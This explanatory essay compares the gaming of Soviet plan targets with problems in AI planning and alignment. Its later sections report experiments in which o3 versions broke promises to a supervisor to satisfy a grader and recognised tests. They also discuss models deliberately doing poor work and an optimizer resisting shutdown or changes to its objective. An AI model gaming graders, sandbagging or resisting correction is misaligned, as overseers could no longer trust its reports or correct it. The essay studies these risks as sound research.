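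Alec Nove argued that managers probably cheated about as much in one year as in another, so false reports inflated the figures for Soviet output but not for its growth. But the party cases came in waves, with peaks during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. The frauds were also larger in the years with more cases. A crackdown would normally catch smaller offences, so Harrison thinks managers did cheat more in those years. Growth figures based on their reports would then be too high as a wave built up and too low as it ended.

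Khrushchev's push to match American meat consumption by 1965 led to a national scandal. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader of the Ryazan region, promised very large deliveries, and other regions copied him. They slaughtered breeding stock, counted future deliveries as past ones, and sold the same meat to the state more than once. A region could fill its quota by buying meat from its neighbours, but this couldn't work once every region tried it. Larionov shot himself when the fraud was exposed.

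### Why liars claimed 101 percent

In the 16 cases where Harrison's draft gives the figure, the median false report was 100.9 percent of the plan. Managers could as easily have invented much more output, and the state paid generously for beating the plan. They kept their claims modest because of the ratchet effect, in which good reported results today raise tomorrow's target, whether or not the output exists.

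The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this effect in 1980, and a simple version shows how much of the incentive it destroys. Suppose a manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit above target, and planners add a share λ of any excess to the next year's target. One extra unit this year earns him *b*. It raises next year's target by λ, which costs him λ*b*. But his excess next year is then smaller by λ, so planners add less to the target after that. The effect on the target shrinks to λ(1 − λ) in the second year, λ(1 − λ)² in the third, and so on. If he discounts future money at a rate *r* per year, his losses are worth this much today:

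*b*λ/(1 + *r*) + *b*λ(1 − λ)/(1 + *r*)² + … = *b* × λ/(*r* + λ)

Subtracting the losses from *b* leaves his lasting reward for the extra unit:

*b* × *r*/(*r* + λ)

Suppose the bonus *b* is 100 rubles, λ is 0.4 and *r* is 0.1. For producing an extra unit, the manager gains 100 rubles now but loses 40 next year, 24 the year after, then 14.40, and so on. Those losses are worth 80 rubles today, so the bonus is really worth only 20 rubles, a fifth of *b*. He won't produce the extra unit if avoiding the trouble is worth more than 20 rubles to him.

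The formula assumes that he keeps his job and stays above target. If he expects to move on soon, he may value next year's money half as much as this year's (*r* = 1), and the same bonus is worth 71 rubles. Moving managers between jobs therefore weakens the ratchet, but a manager who is about to leave has little reason to look after the machines.

An AI planner could easily make the ratchet worse. A system that learned quickly from past output might raise the next target by 90 percent of any excess, and the bonus would then be worth only 10 rubles. The planner could promise to ignore what it learned, but that would work only if managers believed it. Alternatively, it could estimate capacity from something managers don't control, such as the performance of identical machines in other factories.

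### Punish or help

When a factory missed its plan, its superiors usually couldn't tell whether the manager had slacked or the plan had been impossible. Markevich, in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, models this as a game in which the manager knows whether an order is feasible and decides whether to work, while the dictator sees only that the order has failed. Punishment gets the order carried out if the manager was lazy, but achieves nothing if the order was impossible.

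Let *Q* be the value of getting an order carried out, *C* the cost of punishing someone, and α the share of orders that are impossible from the start. Suppose the order isn't important enough for the dictator to pay for both punishment and extra resources. In equilibrium, managers shirk on this share of the feasible orders:

α/(1 − α) × *C*/(*Q* − *C*)

At that level, the dictator does equally well on average by punishing a failure or letting it go. If *Q* is 100, *C* is 20 and a fifth of all orders are impossible, managers shirk on one feasible order in 16. If half the orders are impossible, they shirk on one feasible order in four, because bad planning makes it harder to tell whether a failure is the manager's fault.

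Better computing would therefore help planners discipline managers as well as calculate plans. If orders were nearly always feasible, a planner could be fairly sure that a failure was the manager's fault, and managers would know this.

Markevich compared the model with decisions by the bureau of the party's control commission, which could both punish officials and find them supplies. In 1934, for example, the bureau proposed giving a chemical plant 200 extra tons of sulphur. He coded 507 economic cases from six years between 1934 and 1951.

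| Response to the failure or offence | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Help, with a threat | 35 |
| Punishment without help | 28 |
| Punishment and help | 18 |
| Threat without help | 14 |
| Help without threat or punishment | 5 |

More than half of the cases ended with some kind of help, such as extra materials or an inspector who put pressure on the factory's suppliers. This help softened the consequences of failure much as the soft budget constraint did. The bureau was more likely to punish without helping in cases of theft, false reports or bad quality, where the manager's guilt was clearer. It mostly responded to large shortfalls with threats and help.

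The model fits the most common responses but doesn't explain why the bureau so often made threats without offering help. The bureau punished someone in about two-thirds of its economic cases in 1937, fewer than a tenth in 1940 and nearly nine-tenths in 1948. Some of this variation reflects changes in the commission's standing, and the 1948 figure is based on only 37 cases.

Officials were often lenient even about proven fraud. The courts jailed most of the people they convicted in 1946 and 1947 and sentenced four to death, but party investigators usually settled for a reprimand or a demotion. Harrison suggests that leaders after Stalin knew their plans could be mistaken and tolerated discreet lies that spared them from admitting it. A Soviet joke similarly portrayed Brezhnev as pretending that a stopped train was moving.

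### Grain that had to be delivered

The worst consequences came in China, where a famine in 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in the countryside. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), by Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, found that the countryside as a whole kept enough grain to avoid a severe famine, and that the deaths depended on how unevenly the state had taken the rest.

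The state set each region's grain deliveries in advance, based on the harvest it expected, and took a larger share from regions that usually grew more. It did not adjust the deliveries when the harvest failed. In an invented example, each region needs 100 units of grain to feed its people.

| | Fertile region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 130 |
| Required delivery | 90 | 20 |
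| Planned to keep | 110 | 110 |
| Harvest after a 15 percent fall | 170 | 110.5 |
| Left after delivery | 80 | 90.5 |

The two regions together grow 280.5 units and need only 200, yet both go hungry, and the fertile one suffers more. Meng and her co-authors found this pattern in the Chinese data. During the famine, death rates were higher in the regions that grew more food per person, which was not true in other years. They estimate that rigid procurement accounts for roughly a third to two-fifths of the deaths, which leaves more than half to other causes.

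False reports helped to make the system rigid. In 1958 local officials competed to announce impossible harvests. When grain ran short the next year, the leadership suspected peasants and village cadres of hiding it, and sent people to search for it. An official who honestly reported a bad harvest sounded the same as one who was hiding grain, and he risked punishment as an opponent of Mao's policies. A modern planner could estimate the harvest from satellite images without relying on officials' reports. Such an estimate would have saved lives only if the leaders had then agreed to take less grain.

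### English hospitals

Gaming also happens in democracies with a free press. From 2001 the government rated English hospital and ambulance services from zero to three stars, mainly on whether they met its targets. Chief executives of failing services could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). They took much of their account of gaming, including the ratchet effect, from studies of the Soviet economy.

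Under the targets, the reported share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to about 5 percent by early 2004. But some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour clock started only when they came in. Others brought in extra staff for the week when the government took its measurements. Ambulance services were supposed to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and about a third of them had "corrected" some response times to get under the limit.

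One hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying and cancelling follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The managers made the same choice that Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker makes when her pay depends on only one of her tasks, so the problem is not limited to Soviet factories.

Many patients surely did wait less, and Bevan and Hood did not conclude that the improvement was fake. They criticized the government for never setting up the independent checks that would have shown how much of it was real. The worst tricks became public within a few years because England had patients who could complain, doctors with their own professional standards, and auditors who published what they found. A Ukrainian farm worker who knew about the potatoes could write to Moscow, but he risked retaliation from the local bosses he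 was accusing.

### Cotton in the monitors

A planner might prefer to collect its data from machines, as China did with air pollution. Local officials, whose careers depended partly on clean air, used to run the monitoring stations and report the readings. From 2012 the central government automated the stations, which sent their readings straight to Beijing.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal–Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu compared readings from just before and just after the switch. Cities automated on different dates, which allowed 654 such comparisons. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine dust, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no such jump, so the air had not suddenly got dirtier. People also began searching online for face masks and air filters more often, which suggests that the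 old figures had misled them.

This is strong evidence that sensors can stop people from misreporting a physical quantity, though people can still tamper with the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton yarn into the air intakes of automatic monitors, and a court convicted them in 2017. But they had to break into a monitoring station to do it, which is much riskier than writing down a smaller number.

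Cheap sensors and satellite pictures would have exposed many of the Soviet frauds. Anyone looking at Chelyabinsk from above could have seen which apartment blocks had no roofs. A planner could count tanks as they left the factory and weigh potatoes as they arrived, so managers could no longer report output from the first half of September as August's. Stockpiles would also be harder to hide, though managers might still claim to need them.

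Sensors would do less to reveal hidden capacity, because they record only what a machine did, not what it could have done with more effort. Nor would a perfectly accurate scale stop a factory from making its chandeliers too heavy if its target were set by weight.

### AI subordinates

Replacing the managers with AI agents, which have no salaries or careers to protect, might not avoid these problems, because developers train the agents with rewards. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program or another AI model, scores what the agent does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The agent may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that instead, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

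*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether an AI model is following what its grader rewards or what its developers want. The team, from OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents that reversed the two preferences. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

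| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it had learned the grader wanted, even when the company's leaders wanted the opposite. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely during training to side with the grader over users or developers, while its choices between other parties changed much less. In a separate test on another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, believing that the grader wanted something shifted the model's behaviour toward it by 33 percentage points on average. The shift was 86 points for a version that had been trained in how to cheat on tests.

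These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. But the figures show that ordinary capability training can produce this behaviour without anybody intending it.

Reading a model's written reasoning reveals only some of its reward-seeking. In tests designed to bring out this behavior, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 percent. Højmark and colleagues found that some models also recognized such tests and chose the answer that would look good.

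An agent could also be unfaithful without chasing a reward. If it objected to a task, for example, it might deliberately do the work badly without saying so, as a manager might with an order he dislikes. A planner that saw the poor result would not know whether the task was too hard or the agent had held back, which is the problem in Markevich's game.

The likeness to Soviet managers is closest when scoring well conflicts with serving the plan's purpose. The director of tank factory no. 255 knew that the army needed tanks in August and that the ministry would judge him by his report. The late version of o3 faced a similar choice between keeping its promise and scoring well with the grader, and its reasoning often showed that it understood the choice.

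A manager, though, brought his own interests to the job, and Gosplan had to work with them. A model's tendencies come largely from its training, which developers can change. They can fix a flawed grader, retrain the model, and run the same task hundreds of times to see whether its behaviour has improved. They can also give two identical copies opposite beliefs about what their superiors want, an experiment nobody could run on a factory director. If an AI planner's agents started reporting unfinished tanks as finished, their developers might be able to correct all of them with one new version.

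Retraining may not work, however. If a reward-seeking model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it scores as well as a faithful one, so training has nothing to correct. Penalizing bad behaviour may only teach the model which situations the grader checks. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

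Copies of one model might also be worse at exposing each other. Many Soviet frauds came to light because someone involved held a grudge, thought the fraud was wrong or answered to a different boss. Copies with the same training may all keep quiet. Developers could use a differently trained model as an inspector, but they would have to score the inspector too. If they reward it for finding few faults, they repeat the Kirov Plant's mistake, and if they reward it for finding many, it may invent them. They would do better to plant some faults secretly and check that the inspector reports those without inventing others.

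## Can a society's aims be written down and corrected?

According to Gardner, who follows the economist Aron Katsenelinboigen, engineers at the Egorov railway-car works in Leningrad used Leonid Kantorovich's method to plan how they cut sheet metal, and halved their scrap. Steel plants in the region relied on that scrap and ran short. In this account, party officials called Kantorovich to their headquarters to answer for sabotaging the economy, and he escaped only because the military needed him for its atomic programme.

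Other versions differ. Vershik (2007), in *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming*, recalls only that a colleague of Kantorovich's tried to introduce better cutting at the works, and that such proposals conflicted with bonuses for collecting waste. Nemoskva (2026) and Scientific Russia report that the works missed its target for scrap. In Nemoskva's version, planners also demanded a further improvement the next year, which would have required the works to use 101 percent of its metal, and the Academy of Sciences had to explain in writing that this was impossible. The details are unreliable, but in every version someone was relying on the works to produce waste.

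Nobody in Gardner's version lied or disobeyed, and the cutting plan was a good one. Suppose the works needs 90 tonnes of parts a month and cuts them from 100 tonnes of sheet, leaving 10 tonnes of scrap. If it halves the scrap, the steel plants get 5 tonnes less of it, but the works also needs 5 tonnes less sheet. The country gains because nobody has to melt and roll those 5 tonnes again. An official responsible only for the scrap supply would see a loss. To see the gain, planners needed an objective that covered both the works and the steel plants. In the 1960s, a group of Soviet economists tried to write one for the whole economy.

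### One objective for the Soviet Union

The group's main base was the Central Economic-Mathematical Institute, which opened in Moscow in 1963. The group called its project the system for the optimal functioning of the socialist economy. Katsenelinboigen, who took part in the project, describes it in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* (1986). Planners would choose an objective for the country and calculate shadow prices from it. Each enterprise would then maximize its profit at those prices, and by doing so would serve the national objective even if its manager didn't know what that objective was.

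Everything therefore depended on the national objective. Katsenelinboigen writes that it could be to satisfy the people as much as possible. That aim is hard to dispute, but a planner can't use it to work out how many shoes to give up for a tractor.

Ericson (2018), in *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE*, lists three places where the economists hoped to find the missing numbers. Kantorovich took them from political leaders, who would fix the proportions in which they wanted goods. If they wanted two pairs of shoes for every coat, the score would be

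score = min(*shoes*/2, *coats*).

Suppose a plan is scored by how many sets of two pairs of shoes and one coat it produces. A plan with 200 pairs of shoes and 100 coats scores 100. Another 900 coats would add nothing to the score, even in a cold winter. Cosma Shalizi complains in his essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that fixing the proportions only sidesteps the problem of choosing a weight for each good, since somebody still has to choose the proportions.

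Vasily Nemchinov, an older economist who had founded the country's first laboratory for mathematical economics, wanted to base the objective on scientific norms. Scientists can set such norms fairly well for vitamins, but they can't establish how many novels a person needs or how many novels are worth a winter coat. A third economist, Volkonskii, proposed basing the objective on what people demanded, with feedback like a market's. Planners could learn the value of coats this way, but not the value of a cleaner river or a smaller army, because individuals don't buy those for themselves.

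Viktor Novozhilov, who shared the Lenin Prize with Kantorovich and Nemchinov, proposed a method that fixes the output of every final good in advance and minimizes the total labour needed to produce them. Katsenelinboigen objected that this leaves out the question of how much of each good to make. The method also requires planners to decide how many hours of a porter's work equal one hour of a surgeon's.

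Shalizi argues that total profit can't serve as the national objective either. A firm can sensibly pursue profit because profit is a claim on things that other people make, but a whole economy gains nothing by maximizing its claims on itself. Planners would also set the prices that determined the profit.

Gosplan considered the optimizers' results in preliminary discussions, but Ericson reports that they never influenced an actual plan. Gosplan officials objected that an "optimal" plan was at best a forecast, while a real plan had to be an order. The data were also poor: planners had more than 400 million basic norms for the use of materials, many of them deliberately optimistic. Official enthusiasm had faded by the end of the 1970s. Katsenelinboigen counted ten articles on mathematical methods in Gosplan's journal in 1972 and two in 1979, after which the journal dropped its heading for the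 subject.

Katsenelinboigen thought the main obstacle was political. Many leaders had welcomed mathematical planning because it seemed to offer efficiency without requiring them to share power. In his view, an economy's success depended more on people's ability to limit their leaders' intentions, "which may not always be good". A published objective might have helped people do this, since anyone could have seen how many apartments the leadership would give up for a tank. This may be one reason the leaders never wrote one.

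### Goods missing from the objective

Even a government that wanted to write down its aims would probably leave something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out mathematically what happens to the omitted aims when a powerful optimizer pursues the rest.

In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, and more of each is better. All the features draw on the same limited resources, so once those are fully used, more of one means less of another. Each feature has a minimum level. The person gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of the features, and the machine maximizes that objective.

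Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature omitted from the objective is at its minimum. Suppose the objective includes only shoes, and a clinic is still open in the final state. The machine could raise its score by closing the clinic and spending the money on shoes, so that state cannot be final.

In a simple example, a town has 100 million rubles to divide between shoes and clinics. Its people value the result at the square root of shoe spending plus the square root of clinic spending, so each extra million on either adds less than the one before. The town starts with 20 million for shoes and 80 million for clinics, and officials tell an optimizer to maximize shoe spending.

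| Shoes (millions) | Clinics (millions) | Optimizer's score | Value to the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

For the first 30 million, the officials get what they hoped for, because the town was short of shoes. Over the next 30 million, the town loses everything it gained, and after that it is worse off than when it started. The score rises throughout, so the officials can't use it to tell when to stop.

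The damage in this town is limited because the number of clinics can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers omitted features that can get much worse, such as the condition of the groundwater. The theorem assumes, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, if some omitted feature can fall far enough, the optimizer will eventually push people's welfare below any level you name. This is true whichever features the designers choose to mention.

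The model assumes that more of any feature always uses up resources, so it leaves out one kind of protection that exists in real economies. Because healthy workers make more shoes, a planner that maximized only shoe production would still keep some clinics open for workers, though it would have no such reason to keep clinics for pensioners.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied remedies. One is for the optimizer to leave every omitted feature unchanged, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. This would accomplish nothing in the example, because the money for shoes can come only from the clinics, but it would help a town that had been wasting part of its budget. It is also hard to tell a machine to leave many things alone when nobody has written them down.

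A more promising remedy is to keep changing the objective. At the start, an extra million rubles adds about 0.11 to the town's welfare if spent on shoes and 0.06 if spent on clinics, so the objective should favor shoes. Once each has 50 million, extra spending on either adds the same amount, and the officials should stop the optimizer. If it moves 10 million rubles a month from clinics to shoes and the officials review it monthly, they will stop it after three months, at the best possible budget. If it moves 80 million a month, it will have closed the clinics by their first review.

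The guarantee holds only if the optimizer doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react and doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted features. If it might waste resources without limit, the safest course in the model is to switch it off at once. People must also remain able to change the objective, and they must know which features currently matter most. Judging that is much easier than writing a complete objective, but it is still hard in an economy with millions of products. The model also has only one person, so it leaves out disagreements like the one over the clinics.

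### A rising score

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large scoring model's ratings as the "true" score in place of human judgment. They trained smaller models to imitate those ratings, then optimized answers to score well with the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

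One of their methods simply generated many answers and picked the one that the imitation liked best. The true score then roughly followed the curve

*d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the selection had moved from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β depend on the imitation. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the improvement has gone. Larger imitations, and imitations trained on more ratings, allowed more optimization before the decline. The results don't tell us where an economy would peak, but they do suggest that a better proxy postpones the trouble.

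Those models were small and captured little of what people wanted from them. The most natural objection to the clinic example is that a capable AI would never make such a stupid mistake. If a planner tells a current model to reduce scrap at a railway-car works, the reply may well include a question about who uses the scrap. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an optimizer limited to the features on its list, so their assumptions don't cover a model that can identify the missing ones. Planners could have such a model search every draft objective for omissions, which would have greatly helped the Soviet economists.

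The objection is strong when an omission is accidental. But a model that understands a wish may still not act on it, as Højmark and colleagues' 2026 experiments on o3 showed. A model also can't discover a wish that nobody has formed yet. As Shalizi points out, people guess at what they want and at what it would be like to have it, and sometimes they hate the result. A town might ask for streets without cars, get them, and then find that its elderly residents have stopped going out.

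### Three towns and a railway

Shalizi separates the work of choosing weights from the political problem of agreeing on them. No human planner could form a real preference about every product in every place, so most of the weights would be arbitrary. AI could do much of this work, for instance by estimating from purchases how many people would swap a blue sheet for a white one. The political problem is that people want different things, and better estimates may only measure their disagreement more precisely.

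Suppose three towns of equal size have to share one project, and rank the options like this:

| Town | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Clinic | Railway | School |
| East | Railway | School | Clinic |
| South | School | Clinic | Railway |

North and South prefer the clinic to the railway. North and East prefer the railway to the school. But East and South prefer the school to the clinic. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and whichever project the planner picks, two of the three towns would prefer another.

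The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for society while meeting these conditions:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, society's ranking does too.
- Society's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
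- No single person's preferences always prevail.

More computing power doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the planner knows everyone's ranking. The theorem doesn't rule out collective decisions, and voting works well in some cases. If the towns disagree only about how much to spend on one clinic, and each prefers budgets closer to its own favourite, then the middle town's favourite beats every alternative.

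A planner could also get around the theorem by asking how much people care, since Arrow's rules use only the order of their preferences. Suppose a railway would save each person in North 10 hours a year, while a bus service would save each person in East and South 4 hours. If the planner adds up the hours, the railway wins by 10 to 8. If it counts the people who benefit, the buses win by two to one. If people in South are poor and have no other way to get to work, it might count their hours double. An AI could measure all these hours correctly, but the measurements would not determine which rule it should use.

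Citizens could vote on the rule or on the plan. But a full plan is far too long for anyone to read, so they would have to vote on summaries, and Shalizi observes that filling in the details also takes value judgments. A vote for 5 percent more housing leaves the planner to decide whether to build large apartments in Moscow or small ones in Smolensk. A dictator would have the same problem, because he can't form preferences about millions of goods either. Markets avoid the need for a single ranking, at least for goods that people can buy separately, but they give the rich more say, so choosing to rely on markets is also a choice about how much weight each person's preferences get.

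### The AI as parent

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that AI systems might make some of these choices. In one future economy he has imagined, AI systems aligned to human values would give people resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He stressed that he was very uncertain about this. The computer scientist Boaz Barak quotes the suggestion in *All Watched Over* (July 2026) and argues against it.

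Soviet planners decided what factories should make and rewarded managers for making it. A system like the one Amodei describes would decide what people should do with their lives, including whether to give more to someone who nurses a sick parent or to someone who writes songs that nobody hears. People would also learn what the system rewarded and adjust, as factory managers did. If it rewarded songwriting, for example, people might soon write many songs that nobody wanted.

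Barak compares such an AI to a parent who looks after its children's material needs and decides how to reward or punish them, which he thinks is close to a benevolent dictator. His objection applies even if the AI is kind and correct. He holds that nobody, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence, and that a model's good character cannot replace a democratic process. He writes that the United States has thrived because of its checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints or geniuses.

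He accepts that AI will become far more intelligent than people, and that the best systems may be so expensive that a few owners capture most of the benefits. He works on AI safety and takes the risks seriously, but he notes that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms. His essay is less helpful on what the checks would be, because he says that developers must build the distribution of power into AI from the start but doesn't explain how.

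Thinking Machines, the AI company that sells tools for customizing models, has a more specific proposal, which is to have many AIs, each trained by its owners on their own values. It argues that any single place that sets the values of AI becomes "a locus of power to be captured", however well people run it. The company also worries that one set of tastes can pass from model to model and reach every user, because labs use each flagship model to generate training data for the next and to judge its answers. It doesn't think written instructions to a shared model are enough, because they change the model's surface behavior but not its deeper habits. It concedes that people who can thoroughly reshape a model can also make it dangerous.

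Giving each group its own AI works well where groups can act independently. Restaurants, for example, don't have to agree on a menu. But towns on the same railway line have to agree on a timetable, and separate AIs would only make each town better at negotiating.

### Ten faithful AIs and one aquifer

Separate AIs can also do harm that none of their owners chose. Suppose ten farming regions share an underground water supply, and each has an AI that serves it perfectly. One more well brings a region 10 million rubles a year, but lowers the water table and costs every region 3 million. The region that drills still gains 7 million, so each AI recommends drilling. When all ten have drilled, each region gains 10 million a year and loses 30 million, leaving it 20 million worse off even though its AI gave it correct advice.

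A single planner with all ten regions in its objective would drill none of the wells. Coordination through a centre is also simpler to run. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that *n* units need *n* links to a centre but *n*(*n* − 1) links to deal directly with one another, so ten regions would need 10 links instead of 90. A centre can also enforce an agreement better, because it can cut a cheating region off from the whole network. But it could also threaten to cut off a region that complained about the planner.

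The regions could save their water without a planner for everything. They could agree to limit the number of wells, or to charge 27 million rubles a year for each new one, which is what it costs the other nine regions. Their farms and shops could carry on as before, since the regions would only have to agree about water. Agreements like this are hard to reach, and fast AIs might pump the aquifer dry before the governments finished negotiating. So there is a good case for central control of some shared resources, but it weakens as the planner takes over decisions that people could have made separately.

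### How people find out that a plan is wrong

The people who live under a bad plan usually notice before the planner does, and they need a way to make the planner notice. In a market, a shopper who dislikes a coat can buy a different one without explaining why, and the shop soon orders fewer of the first. Elections count people equally and can remove whoever chose the aims, but voters get only one choice every few years for thousands of decisions. People can also quit a job or move to another town. Leaving is better evidence than a complaint because people have to give something up to do it, although those they leave may never learn why.

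Soviet citizens had weak versions of all of these. Ballots carried one candidate, and an unhappy shopper had few other places to shop. Citizens could also write to the authorities, which Boldyrev and Düppe describe as a basic way of including them in a centralized state, though officials lost nothing by ignoring the letters. Kantorovich wrote to the Supreme Soviet in 1937, sending a report on the shortage of books and what to do about it. Gosplan answered his later planning proposals with "you do your job, we do ours", as his son-in-law remembered it.

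Katsenelinboigen describes a Soviet research group under A. Ya. Lerner that was designing rewards to get workers to report their true capacity to planners. Lerner lost his job after saying he wanted to emigrate to Israel, and the research made little further progress. In the 1970s, economists also forecast that Soviet output per head would not overtake America's by the 1990s. Katsenelinboigen suggests that such unwelcome findings help explain why the country had no long-range plan.

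Soviet authorities did correct some mistakes. In Kantorovich's account, quoted by Nemoskva, taxi drivers often stood idle because they refused short trips. Vershik remembers that in about 1959 the authorities asked Kantorovich to rework the fares, and that he gave 15 to 20 mathematicians a problem each and a week to finish. They recommended a fixed charge at the start of every ride, with a lower rate per kilometre. The government adopted the starting charge in 1961, and Vershik says the team's predictions about demand proved accurate. This mistake was unusually easy to fix because passengers saw the problem themselves, one decision could change the fares, and the change probably threatened nobody important.

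An AI planner would need information about mistakes that are hard to see and that powerful people would rather leave uncorrected. Shops could report which coats people reject, provided that people had other coats to choose from. For things that nobody buys, such as clean groundwater, it would need measurements by people whose jobs don't depend on the planner. They should measure many things that the objective leaves out, since an optimizer is most likely to degrade those.

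The planner would also have to change things slowly enough for people to react. If it recalculated every night, it would make about 1,460 plans between two elections four years apart. Most of the changes would be harmless, and officials could safely let it reroute trucks without asking. Before a public review, they might let it close only a few clinics, and no mines that would flood once closed and never reopen.

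Finally, people must be able to change the planner's objective or stop it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) counts this among the central alignment problems. Researchers want AI agents to value a shutdown or modification as much as people do, or at least to be indifferent to it. An optimizer with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, because replacing that objective will usually lower its score on the original one. A planner that runs a whole economy also has unusual means of resisting, because it allocates the auditors' computers, the newspapers' paper and parliament's electricity. The people who might overrule it would need supplies that it doesn't control, so some of the economy would have to stay outside the plan.

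Officials could test their authority with drills. They would order the planner, without warning, to adopt a different objective for one region, then check whether the deliveries changed and how quickly. A planner that recognized a drill might comply only because it was a drill, so the drills would have to be indistinguishable from real orders. The easiest way to ensure that would be to use real orders, by letting a few regions change their objectives every year.
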